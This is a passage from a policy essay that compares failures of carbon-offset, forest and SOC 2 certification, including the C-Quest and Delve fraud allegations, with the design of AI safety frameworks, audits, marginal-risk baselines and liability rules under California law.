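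Multiplying the first two rows gives 84% for the projects and 30% for the independent studies, so the surveys alone could inflate credits almost threefold. The largest error came from another assumption, the share of firewood that does not grow back. If the trees regrow, burning less of their wood saves little carbon dioxide in the long run. A project that put this share at 90% when it was really 30% would triple its already inflated credits.

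Overall, Gill-Wiehl and colleagues estimate that the projects received 9.2 times as many credits as they had earned. Developers objected that usage rates from other programmes may not apply to theirs, and a company with better stoves and regular follow-up visits could well do better than average. To allow for this, Gill-Wiehl and colleagues tested wide ranges, including adoption rates from 40% to 92%. Projects using a method that meters fuel or tracks its sales received only 1.5 times as many credits as they had earned. This is partly because the researchers accepted those projects' usage data as reported, but meters and sales records do deserve more trust than answers people give to be polite.

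In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel and colleagues asked whether investors would have built Indian wind farms without credits from the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN offset scheme. They found that at least 52% of the credits went to farms that appeared more profitable than farms investors had built without credits. Some of these farms may still have needed the credits, since developers can have trouble getting a loan even for an attractive site. But the 52% also leaves out less profitable farms, some of which would probably have been built anyway.

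*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects with 51 studies of similar measures that earned no credits. The projects had received almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all credits ever issued. Less than 16% of the projects' credits represented real reductions. The share was 11% for cookstoves and 25% for avoided deforestation, while wind power and improved forest management showed no statistically significant reduction. West, Haya and Gill-Wiehl co-wrote the paper, which draws on their earlier work, so it is not an independent check on those findings.

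Projects that destroy HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that refrigerant factories produce as waste, did best, at 68%. A factory that nobody pays or orders to destroy the gas has little reason to do so, which makes the baseline easier to estimate. But an applicant can still distort it. Schneider and Kollmuss reported in 2015 that some Russian plants produced more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it.

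### Falsified surveys at C-Quest Capital

All of these projects could have received too many credits without anyone lying. US prosecutors allege outright fraud at C-Quest Capital, which ran cookstove projects in Africa and Asia. On 2 October 2024, they announced charges against its former chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe, and its former head of carbon accounting, Tridip Goswami.

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme* (2024), surveys from Malawi and Zambia came back in August 2021 showing about half the savings the company had expected. Newcombe allegedly wrote, "This is a disaster for us." Prosecutors say Goswami, Newcombe and the chief operating officer, Jason Steele, agreed to change the results and had an outsider fill in survey forms to match.

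Employees also allegedly rebuilt or repaired missing and broken stoves in the survey samples, then reported them as working. An auditor who later visited those homes would have found working stoves, but those stoves no longer represented the thousands outside the sample. According to the indictment, the company gained millions of extra credits worth tens of millions of dollars, and Newcombe and others used the inflated figures to win an investment agreement worth up to $250 million.

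Steele pleaded guilty to three conspiracy charges and is cooperating. Newcombe denied the charges through a spokesperson, OPIS reported in *US Attorneys Unseal Criminal Fraud Charges Against Former CQC Executives*. Goswami also denies them and argues that his work was technical, not financial, reddmonitor reported in *Conflicts of interest and Verra's cancellation*. Prosecutors declined to charge the company because it had reported the misconduct before they knew about it, cooperated fully and agreed to cancel credits.

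Verra reviewed 22 of C-Quest's 26 cookstove projects and found 5,004,915 excess credits. It cancelled that many credits at the company's request. The criminal case has moved slowly. Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Next Newcombe hearing set for 2026 due to former CEO's health* (2025) reported the delay, and the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *United States v. Newcombe* lists no filing after the indictment.

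Verra calculated the excess using its own methods, so the five million are the credits C-Quest would not have received if it had applied those methods correctly. The remaining credits could still overstate the savings for the reasons Gill-Wiehl and colleagues give, because catching forged data does not correct a formula that is too generous.

### Baselines set by the registry

In November 2023 Verra published a new method for forest-protection projects in which Verra leads the setting of baselines instead of the developer. The method forecasts forest loss across a whole region and divides it among areas according to risk. This makes it harder for every project to claim that its own forest would have been cleared next. West and colleagues would prefer governments to set regional baselines, partly so that private projects don't take credit for a government crackdown on illegal clearing.

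They also suggest dynamic baselines, which are based on what happens in matched forest during the project instead of a forecast made beforehand. In the earlier example, the matched forest loses 100 hectares, so the project earns credit for 20 hectares instead of 220. But good matches may be scarce and can disappear over a long project. Somebody could also damage the comparison forest on purpose to make the project look better.

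If someone other than the developer sets the baseline, the developer loses one way to game it. But California's experience suggests that developers will then look for forests that earn more credits under the official baseline. A registry may also have a reason to be generous. Verra, for example, charges a fee on each credit it issues.

The Core Carbon Principles label is meant to separate good credits from bad across all the registries. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an independent governance body, first approves a registry's general rules and then assesses its methods one type at a time. A credit can carry the label only if the council has approved both its registry and its method. In August 2024 the council refused eight renewable-energy methods, covering about 236 million credits, because their tests of additionality were too weak. It approved Verra's new forest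 method that November and has since approved the metered method for cookstoves.

The council refused methods that covered so many credits, which suggests that it is willing to disappoint sellers. But it judges methods rather than individual projects, so its approval can't show whether a developer chose a forest that made its results look better or forged a survey.

There is much less evidence on these repairs than on the problem. The metered cookstoves are the most encouraging result. The new forest baselines are harder to judge, because a project has to run for several years before anyone can compare it with similar forest.

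Official approval has not ended the complaints either. *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (The Straits Times, December 2026) reported claims that the cookstove project may be "systematically over credited". Critics doubt that auditors working remotely can check stove use in a conflict zone. A UN meeting in February is due to consider their concerns.

### Safety frameworks under California's SB 53

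California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it will then apply and how it protects the model from theft. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover but lets the developer decide most of the answers.

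Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that helps a beginner make a biological weapon, and another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". If both release such a model without delay, only the first has clearly broken its framework. That developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million, so the law gives developers a reason to promise less.

The case for this design is that regulators know less than developers about a technology that changes every few months. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that acting too early could lock in rules that don't work, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets developers design their own risk management, makes them disclose the evidence for it and gives government bodies a role in checking it. According to the paper, California still has to settle how detailed the frameworks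 need to be. If a developer's commitments are too vague, nobody can verify whether it has kept them.

Publishing the frameworks also gives some protection. Researchers can compare them, and SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the developer can still change its target. In May 2025, before SB 53 became law, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that one of its security standards had to stop, about a week before announcing that it was applying the standard to a new model. Stopping every insider may have been unrealistic, but a reviewer who arrived after the change would have checked the company against the easier version.

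### What a compliance review can find

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood and colleagues describe a review in which an outside party checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The reviewer could read internal records, interview staff and look at test results. Suppose a framework requires that, before each release, the developer test whether the model can help with cyberattacks and a named executive sign off. The reviewer can establish whether the test took place, whether its result crossed the stated threshold, and whether the executive had seen that result before signing.

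The paper describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of such a review. It expects reviews to improve compliance and give staff, boards and outsiders more confidence. The reviews also cost money, expose secrets to more people and can damage a developer's reputation.

These reviews are useful because a company under pressure to release a model may skip steps it promised to take. But a reviewer who confirms that the company took every step is like the auditor who confirmed the loss of 80 hectares. Confirming the steps doesn't show whether the threshold was low enough or the test hard enough. A careful reviewer could at least list the commitments that are too vague to check, which would make it embarrassing for a company to write vague ones.

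The Illinois Act requires an outside review from 2028, while SB 53 does not require one. Because the Illinois Act requires each developer to follow its own published framework, auditors will check every company against a different target. A clean report could look the same whether a company's framework is weak or strict, unless readers compare the frameworks themselves.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well as with the company's own policies, and to be free to define their own measures instead of accepting the company's. They also want audit criteria protected against gaming. Their approach depends on auditors willing to tell a client that its target is too low.

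### Marginal risk as a baseline

Developers often judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made an influential case for this measure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It's a sensible idea, since a model that repeats a library book gives an attacker little new help. It is also the closest match in AI to a carbon baseline:

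marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

A higher baseline makes both carbon projects and AI developers look better. A carbon project subtracts its actual emissions from its baseline, so it benefits from claiming that the forest was about to disappear. An AI developer benefits from claiming that the dangerous help its model gives was already available elsewhere, because it subtracts that baseline from the actual risk.

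Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Participants in a trial wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those who could also use Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. The Opus 4 group scored about 2.5 times as high as the internet-only group, but only 1.5 times as high as the group with Sonnet 4, which was released on the same day. Anthropic used the internet-only group as its baseline and applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4, partly because it couldn't rule out the danger.

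A developer that always compared its new model with the latest one on the market could let risk climb without ever reporting much of an increase. If each release adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, the total more than doubles after eight releases. OpenAI's April 2025 framework avoids this in its threshold for biological and chemical risk by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that doesn't rise when a competitor releases something dangerous.

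The same framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic included a similar provision in its 2024 policy, reasoning that it would then add little to the danger. If several developers reason this way, the least careful of them sets the baseline for the rest, even if each is right about its own contribution.

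AI differs from carbon in an important way, because researchers can run the comparison by giving one group the model and another only the internet, whereas nobody can watch the same forest with and without a project. An outside evaluator could therefore repeat a developer's trial with a different control group. The trial would still measure plans written by volunteers, not attacks, and using those plans to estimate the risk of attacks takes a lot of judgement.

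The financial incentives also differ. A carbon project earns more for every extra tonne in its baseline, whereas an AI developer gains mainly by staying below a threshold that would trigger costly safeguards or delay a release. The developer therefore has most reason to bias its comparison when a result is close to the threshold. It can also raise its own baseline by releasing one dangerous model and then describing the next as only a small increase in risk, much as the Russian plants produced the gas they then earned credits for destroying.

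### Thresholds set by regulators

Regulators in other industries set some safety targets themselves. Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe require manufacturers of large airliners to show that a catastrophic system failure is extremely improbable, which they generally interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer does the analysis but can't loosen the target.

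AI laws contain numbers too, but most of these numbers define who or what the law covers. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California and Illinois define a catastrophe partly by the number of people killed or injured and the amount of damage. None of these figures sets a limit on how likely a catastrophe may be before a developer has to stop.

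| Scheme | What the applicant is measured against | Who decides what is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The standard's requirements for managing AI | Largely the company, which sets its own risk criteria |
| AIUC-1 | Requirements and tests for AI agents | AIUC, the standard owner |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | The Act and, once they exist, harmonised standards | The provider judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, within those rules |
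| EU code of practice | The signatory's own framework and the code's commitments | The signatory, though the AI Office can challenge it |
| SB 53 and the Illinois Act | The law's duties and the developer's own framework | Largely the developer |
| AAL-1 to AAL-4 | Company policies, regulations and best practice | Partly the auditor |

AIUC-1 comes closest to an ordinary forest standard, because an outside body writes the requirements. This avoids the applicant's bias but not that of the standard's owner, AIUC, which wants companies to buy both certificates and insurance. An outside body also writes ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard requires each company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

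A regulator can't simply copy the airliner rule. Engineers estimate failure rates from component tests and millions of flights, but nobody has comparable data on how often an AI model would help cause a catastrophe. A made-up probability limit would look rigorous and encourage developers to produce whatever calculation met it. Fixed tests carry the risk Wijen described for forest standards, because developers could train models to pass them without making the models safer. As happened with California's forests, applicants would look for whatever an official average or category had missed.

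A regulator could set rules for the comparison before setting the final threshold. It could require every developer that relies on marginal risk to include a control group with no AI tools, publish the result beside any other comparison, and keep the same control conditions from one release to the next. Developers would still argue about how much extra help is too much, but they could no longer make the increase look smaller by changing what they measured it against.

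## Who checks the auditors and what a false certificate costs

Rules on fees, scope and baselines help only if auditors follow them. In the honesty condition, *p* × *L* > *V*, the chance of getting caught (*p*) and the loss that follows (*L*) both depend on who checks the auditor.

### The accreditation body's reach

FSC leaves the job of checking auditors to ASI, which it set up and still formally owns. Since 2017 ASI has had its own supervisory board, and FSC has no say in which certifiers it approves or suspends, according to FSC's *FAQ* (2020). FSC also pays ASI for some investigations.

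ASI evaluates every certifier once a year. A complaint or other evidence can prompt extra visits, some of them unannounced, as FSC's *Response to recent media report by ICIJ* (2023) explains. In a compliance assessment, such as the one at HVP, ASI visits the certificate holder itself to check whether the certifier's conclusions were correct. This is FSC's closest equivalent to the Gujarat backchecks.

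ASI can recheck only a small share of certificates this way. When SCS assessed HVP, it managed about 200 forest and 4,000 chain-of-custody certificates worldwide, according to ASI. If ASI rechecked 20 of those 4,200 at random each year, each certificate would have a 1 in 210 chance of a recheck that year. At those odds, if refusing a false certificate meant losing a client worth $10,000, SCS would be better off financially by refusing only if getting caught cost it more than $2.1 million.

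Losing its accreditation could cost a large certifier that much, but ASI is unlikely to impose that penalty for one bad audit. Suspension also hurts honest clients, who may have to find another certifier, and a large certifier has thousands of such clients. ASI therefore has good reason to save suspension for the worst cases, such as the ghost audits it found in 2024.

Complaints help ASI decide what to check, but outsiders can't challenge an audit without being able to read it. Earthsight, the campaign group that investigated IFP, wants FSC to publish summaries of chain-of-custody audits and of the audits at certifiers' head offices.

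### What journalists found in the records

For *Deforestation Inc.* (2023), the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and 39 media partners looked for certified companies in records that certifiers could have checked. ICIJ's *How we used data to expose flaws in hundreds of green claims* describes the method. Over nine months, 140 journalists in 27 countries collected court filings, government fines, trade data and reports by environmental groups. They reviewed nearly 2,000 cases involving 410 companies and looked up each company in the databases of FSC, PEFC and other schemes. The final analysis included only cases that arose while a certificate was valid.

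ICIJ found that governments, campaigners, local communities and others had accused more than 340 certified companies of environmental crimes or other wrongdoing since 1998. Government agencies or courts had fined or convicted about 50 of them while they held certificates. ICIJ also identified 48 auditing firms that had certified companies facing such charges.

The figure of 50 is stronger evidence than the figure of 340, because an accusation may be wrong. Even a conviction doesn't prove that a certificate was false, since the offence may have been minor or outside what the certificate covered. ICIJ's counts also don't give a failure rate, and 340 companies over 25 years may be a small share of all certificate holders.

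But the true number is almost certainly higher, because many government databases don't name offenders and officials inspect few companies. From 2019 to 2021, EU authorities checked less than 1% of timber importers and traders each year.

In Finland, courts had fined two certified forestry companies for felling trees in protected areas. Their auditors left the fines out of the audit reports, which is harder to excuse than missing a hidden crime, and both companies kept their certificates.

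Linda Brown, who co-founded SCS, told ICIJ that critics were "trying to use the exception to prove the rule". ASI said it had blocked 88 FSC-certified companies in five years, but declined to explain how companies certified by auditors it had accredited later faced accusations. FSC objected that many of the claims were too broad to answer and that one French case involved controlled wood, not wood from an FSC-certified forest. It also said nobody had presented it with the Brazilian environment agency's investigations, though ICIJ had found the agency's records on a government website.

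### Ukrainian beech in Ikea chairs

In *Flatpacked Forests* (2020), Earthsight traced Ikea chairs to beech forests in the Ukrainian Carpathians. Foresters there may remove diseased or damaged trees to protect the rest, a practice called sanitary felling. Ukrainian law restricts it from April to mid-June, when animals are breeding.

Government inspectors found that the state forestry enterprise at Velyky Bychkiv had illegally licensed sanitary felling on more than 100 sites during that season in 2018. Earthsight calculated that more than half of the saleable wood harvested there in those weeks was illegal. A local company, VGSM, bought three quarters of the enterprise's commercial beech and sold nearly all its output, directly or through a Romanian factory, to Ikea. The enterprise, VGSM and the factory all held FSC certificates, and successive FSC audits reported none of these problems. VGSM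 and Ikea denied wrongdoing.

FSC replied that there had been no breach. Its certifiers and ASI read the law as banning sanitary felling only in areas that the local authority designates, and the logging had taken place elsewhere. FSC accepted that the conflicting readings caused "serious confusion" and wrote to the Ukrainian authorities for clarification.

The law may well have been unclear, but government inspectors had taken the stricter view two years earlier, and FSC asked for clarification only after Earthsight published its report. The auditors could at least have recorded the disagreement. ASI had already faulted SGS, another certifier in Ukraine, for a similar omission. SGS's auditors knew about a corruption investigation involving a certificate holder but left their evaluation of it out of the audit report.

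The forestry enterprise had little to fear from the inspectors either. A campaigner told Mongabay that the inspectors could have fined it only $20 and had not done so (*Ikea using illegally sourced wood from Ukraine, campaigners say*, 2020). After Earthsight's report, the authorities said they had opened criminal proceedings, and Ikea said it would ask FSC to audit its supply chain.

Earthsight says that activists, not FSC's own checks, exposed almost all the scandals involving FSC-certified companies. This may be true of the scandals that reach the news, but the news rarely covers companies that FSC removes quietly. By June 2020, FSC had ended the certificates of 29 Ukrainian organisations. Satellite and other remote-sensing monitoring had also led it to reject four state forestry enterprises because of illegal amber mining.

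### A suspension the certifier missed

Samise, a Brazilian company, held a concession to log 59,408 hectares of national forest in the Amazon. In May 2023 the federal agency ICMBio suspended all of Samise's operations after finding logs with the company's tags on a neighbouring farm, according to Earthsight's *Watch your step! The Dutch decking built with suspect Amazon timber*. The suspension lasted 39 days, and Samise kept its FSC certificate throughout.

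The *Company Response* (2026) from Samise's certifier, Imaflora, says that Samise never mentioned the suspension and that Imaflora didn't find out until August, when another agency published its own suspension. Imaflora suspended the certificate within a week. FSC's *Company Response* (2026) confirms that certificate holders must obey the law but have no specific duty to report a government suspension. FSC expects auditors to find such problems, so a company that keeps quiet may have months before the next audit.

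Imaflora suspended Samise's certificate four times and cancelled it on 24 March 2026, the day Earthsight shared its findings with Imaflora. Imaflora called the timing a coincidence. A court had convicted Samise six months earlier over logs whose origin nobody could trace. Samise denies tampering with logs and says weather had worn away the markings.

Mongabay's *Dutch importers linked to suspect Amazon timber, investigation finds* (2026) reported that Brazil's forest service permanently ended the concession on 18 June. On 30 June, FSC (2026) announced that it had asked ASI to investigate concerns about certificate holders' reporting duties and certifiers' diligence. The announcement did not name the report that raised these concerns.

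Suspending a certificate doesn't necessarily stop sales under the label. During Samise's first suspension alone, Dutch importers received more than 1,000 cubic metres of its timber through a Brazilian sawmill. Earthsight found that some of the wood shipped while the certificate was suspended carried FSC claims. A suspended company must notify its certified customers within three days, and Samise says it did. FSC updates its public database but doesn't contact the buyers itself.

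### Matching invoices and testing wood

A chain-of-custody auditor normally sees one company's records. ASI collects records from companies along a supply chain and compares each sale with the matching purchase, a process FSC calls transaction verification. If a trader reports selling 400 cubic metres of certified plywood but its customers report buying 1,000 from it, ASI investigates where the other 600 came from.

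This helps catch companies that hide sales from their certifier. One Chinese exporter sold plywood that broke FSC's rules but told its certifier that it had sold no FSC material between 2020 and July 2024. It had made false reports for years before FSC blocked it and three other companies in May 2026. FSC had also blocked four companies in October 2025.

ASI can widen a check as it learns more. FSC's *Preliminary Results of the Eurasia Birch Wood Panel Investigation* reports that ASI added nine brokers and traders that never physically handle the wood. But ASI could not trace all the birch to its source, which FSC's *Final results of the birch plywood supply chain investigation* attributes to missing documents, uncooperative companies, and certificates that ended before the investigation did.

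Matching invoices also won't expose illegal wood that had false papers from the start if every later record agrees with them, but investigators can test the wood itself. Trees absorb different proportions of the heavier and lighter forms of elements such as oxygen and hydrogen, depending partly on local rainfall. A laboratory can measure these proportions and compare them with those in samples from known locations. The method is usually better at ruling out a claimed origin than at identifying the true one, and it needs good reference samples. FSC is helping World Forest ID, a research project, build a large collection.

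FSC no longer certifies wood from Russia or Belarus, and World Forest ID found problems with birch products from countries bordering them. FSC said it had limited ability to identify the companies involved because the published results were anonymous. FSC was already investigating more than 800 certificate holders in the region.

DNA tests can show whether a log came from a particular stump, but someone also has to check the laboratory. Samise used such a test in court to argue that the logs on the neighbouring farm were not from its concession. The judge accepted that commissioning the test showed good faith and lifted ICMBio's suspension. Earthsight later found that a co-owner of the laboratory's parent company also owned Samise. Samise stands by the test.

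### The accusations against Delve

The nearest digital example is the SOC 2 security report. An independent accounting firm decides how to test a supplier's controls, examines the evidence and gives its opinion. State boards license these firms, and another firm reviews a sample of their work about every three years under the profession's peer-review system.

Delve is an American start-up that sells software to help companies prepare for SOC 2 and other security and privacy audits. In *Delve*, the anonymous author DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of faking compliance for hundreds of customers. The author claims to work for a former client and to have investigated with people from other clients. The investigation began after somebody emailed a few hundred Delve clients about confidential audit reports in a Google spreadsheet that anyone could open.

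According to DeepDelver, clients could pass by accepting forms that Delve had already filled in, including a risk assessment with ten standard risks and minutes of board meetings that never took place. Delve then allegedly wrote the auditor's tests and conclusions before any independent review, and an audit firm signed them. DeepDelver says that Delve presented the firms as American, when they were Indian companies working through American shells. A client could also publish a page listing impressive security measures before doing any work.

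The accusers say that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. If an audit firm signed the same conclusions for almost every supplier, a customer could learn nothing about a particular supplier from the firm's opinion.

Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Small software companies often use the same cloud services and similar controls, so honest reports about them would share a lot of text. But a template can't explain an auditor's conclusion written before the auditor saw any evidence. The dates on the drafts and the auditors' working papers would therefore be better evidence than the number of matching reports.

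The price was also low. DeepDelver's company negotiated Delve's offer down from $15,000 to $6,000, and Delve added an ISO 27001 security certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, that would be $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the test never took place. In Gujarat, too, a price below the cost of the measurements was a sign that auditors weren't taking them.

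DeepDelver admits that their company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. The admission makes the author look less like an innocent victim, but it makes the account more believable in one respect. A client that gets a clean report quickly and cheaply has little reason to complain about the auditor. The customers who rely on the report have more reason to complain, but they can't see how the auditor reached its conclusions.

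The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory. Delve's chief operating officer confirmed that the two had "parted ways", according to UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Several clients, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to rival platforms. These decisions damaged Delve's business but don't establish that it committed fraud. Investors and clients mostly can't demand the working papers that would help settle whether it did, but courts and the accounting profession's disciplinary bodies can.

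### How California could remove an AI auditor

SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency six things to consider when it writes procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in its application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence
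- lapses in cybersecurity

An IVO that signed conclusions written by somebody else, as Delve's auditors allegedly did, would fall under several of these. But the law doesn't require the agency to repeat any of an IVO's tests, so it might not find out.

The IVO's yearly report is unlikely to reveal much, because the IVO need not disclose how many systems it assessed, how many failed or whether any later caused harm. An IVO that passed every client could comply without disclosing that.

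The text on GovBuddy also lets IVOs redact the documents they send to the agency, as well as the public versions. Besides trade secrets, they may remove anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions in any published version, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted documents for five years. The agency should insist on seeing those documents when it investigates an IVO.

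The 2025 draft would have let the Attorney General revoke an auditor's designation if the auditor's methods became obsolete or a system it had certified caused significant harm. It would also have made every designation expire after three years. The final law contains none of these provisions, although the agency could add similar ones. Harm is a crude test of an auditor, since even a careful one will sometimes pass a system that later fails, but a serious accident should still prompt someone to reopen the audit.

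AB 1405 relies more on people who report misconduct. By January 2029, the agency must let anyone report a registered AI auditor online. It may then investigate and, if it finds a violation, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. The auditor must first have a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The law sets no fine of its own, but nobody may sell covered AI audits without registering, so removal could end that part of an auditor's business.

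An audit firm's employees are in a good position to see a false audit. AB 1405 bars the firm from stopping or punishing employees who report it to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, provided they have reasonable cause to believe it broke the law. The firm can't use an employment contract to silence them either. The clause would protect a junior auditor whose boss told her to sign a report before the evidence arrived, but not an engineer at the audited developer who knew the evidence was false.

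Registered auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, according to CalMatters. That evidence would help an investigator work out whether an auditor did the tests before writing the conclusions. But customers can't easily report a bad audit, because the auditor has to give its report only to the developer.

The law treats accountants differently. If the agency finds that a licensed accounting firm has broken the rules, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board knows how to judge an auditor's independence and paperwork, but it may need outside help to judge whether a test of an AI model was sound.

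### Who pays when a certified system causes harm

The protection from lawsuits that SB 813 first offered certified developers shrank as the bill changed.

| Version | Effect in a lawsuit over harm from AI | Who could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 draft | Certification defeated a claim for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct | The developer and others using the system |
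| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The court presumed that the developer had taken due care, unless evidence showed otherwise | The developer |
| September 2026 law | An audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Potentially either side |

The final version refers to whether an audit took place, not whether the developer passed it. A developer could use a careful audit to show that it had acted responsibly, while an injured person could point to warnings in the audit that the developer had ignored.

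The case for stronger protection is reasonable. A developer that volunteers for an audit pays for it, reveals secrets and creates a record that an opponent's lawyers may later use, so a cautious legal department might advise against it. A legal shield would give developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny that the state doesn't require. Academics and other AI experts who supported the 2025 bill also argued that ordinary regulators could not keep up with the technology, and that companies needed legal clarity as well as safety standards.

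The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that a developer with a certificate would have little financial reason to keep looking for new dangers. It gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the March draft would have barred the family from recovering damages from either the company or the developer. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents claimants' lawyers, argued that courts could already take good safety standards into account without giving anyone immunity.

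A shield would also make a lenient audit much more valuable. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of having to pay $500 million in damages, an expected cost of $10 million. Under a complete shield, a certificate could save the developer that $10 million, which would cover up to 20 audits at $500,000 each until one auditor passed its system. If the certificate is only evidence and reduces the chance of losing by a tenth, it is worth $1 million. The developer still gains from a favourable audit, but has much less reason to shop around for one.

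Lawsuits can expose bad audits as well as punish them, because a court can order a developer to hand over documents that neither the public nor a regulator has seen. A complete shield would end many cases before that happened. The presumption of due care would have been a better compromise. It would have made an injured person's case harder to win, but still let them challenge the audit with evidence.

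SB 813 doesn't settle whether people harmed by a certified system can sue the auditor. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court ruled that financial auditors generally owe a duty of care only to their clients, not to investors who rely on their reports. A court might decide differently if a careless AI audit contributed to a physical injury.

A European case shows that a certifier can be held liable. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was approving its quality system. TÜV said PIP had deceived it too, but in 2021 a Paris appeals court upheld a finding that it had been negligent. TÜV was acting as a notified body, the role that some certifiers will have under the EU AI Act. The prospect of similar claims would give AI auditors a strong reason to do the work they say they have done, but it could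 also raise their insurance costs and drive small firms out of a field that already has few qualified people.

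## Whether labels work at all, and how far the comparison with AI holds

Scandals can show how a label fails, but not how often. Randy Constant made the news because prosecutors caught him, while thousands of organic farmers who sold what they claimed to sell got no coverage. If a scheme had 40,000 certificates and only 1% were false, critics could still find 400 bad cases. Frauds that nobody has discovered have the opposite effect, making a label look more reliable than it is. Researchers get better evidence when they pick forests, farms or food samples without knowing how they will turn out, then compare labeled ones with similar unlabeled ones.

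### Careful companies certify first

Companies that already meet most of a standard are often the most likely to seek its label, because they have the least to change. Suppose 30 careful forest owners lose 0.1% of their trees a year and 70 careless ones lose 0.5%. If only the careful owners get certified, the rate of tree loss is 80% lower in certified forests than in the rest, even though certification hasn't reduced any owner's losses.

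All 30 certificates are accurate, so a buyer who wants wood from a careful owner can rely on them. But they don't help a government that hoped the label would change how owners behave. The same distinction applies to AI labels. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic tools mainly needs to know which developer is more careful, whereas people worried about dangerous models need careless developers to change.

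CDEI found that some companies seek certification because of their values or brand, those in the middle of the market want a commercial reason, and the least engaged may need mandatory rules. Companies that choose certification may therefore already be more careful, so comparing incidents at AI companies with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will probably overstate the certificate's effect. The Illinois Act largely avoids this problem because every large developer must have an audit.

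### What happened in certified forests

Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018), in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, detected no effect of FSC certification on forest loss in Mexico. An earlier version of the analysis, in Blackman and colleagues' 2015 working paper, used yearly satellite images from 2001 to 2012 to follow 64 forest units that held a certificate at some point and 2,946 that never did. The certified units were nearly six times as large on average, farther from cities and mostly communal property, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers instead matched each certified unit with similar uncertified ones and also compared forests before and after certification.

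None of the estimated effects was statistically significant. In the matched comparison, certified units lost an extra 0.03% of their area a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly a quarter less forest loss to about four fifths more. The study therefore rules out a large reduction in forest loss but not a modest one. These forests were losing only about 0.1% of their area a year, so there was little clearing for certification to prevent.

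Early efforts to promote FSC in Mexico had also focused on forests that people already managed well. In a separate study of 35 Mexican forest units, Blackman and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 corrections that auditors had requested. Most dealt with minor procedural matters, and auditors requested social, economic and legal changes more often than environmental changes in the forests.

Results elsewhere vary. Rico-Straffon, Wang and colleagues (2023) found no significant effect of certification on forest loss in logging concessions in the Peruvian Amazon. In *Inviting oversight*, Rana and Sills (2024) used data from 2001 to 2019 to compare certified forest in the Brazilian states of Pará and Rondônia with other forest set aside for sustainable logging. They found strong selection into certification. After they matched similar patches of land, certified forest was still less likely to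 disappear, though this result held better in some regions than in others.

The most encouraging evidence that labels work comes from a study of forest mammals. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues, 2024) paired seven certified logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with seven uncertified ones nearby. Cameras at 474 places took nearly 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species. Those in certified concessions recorded mammals 1.5 times as often as those in uncertified ones. They recorded animals over 100 kilograms, such as forest elephants and gorillas, 2.7 times as often, but showed no difference for animals under 10 kilograms.

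Less hunting is a plausible cause of that pattern. Logging roads let hunters into remote forest, and hunters prefer large animals, which also recover more slowly. FSC-certified companies close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat, give workers other meat to eat and send out rangers. The team found fewer signs of hunting in the certified concessions.

However, seven pairs is a small sample, and the cameras went up after certification, so the study can't show whether the certified companies' land already had more wildlife. The researchers carefully matched the land but could not do the same for the companies' managers. One certified company refused to let them in. At least one of the researchers worked for WWF, which helped set up FSC.

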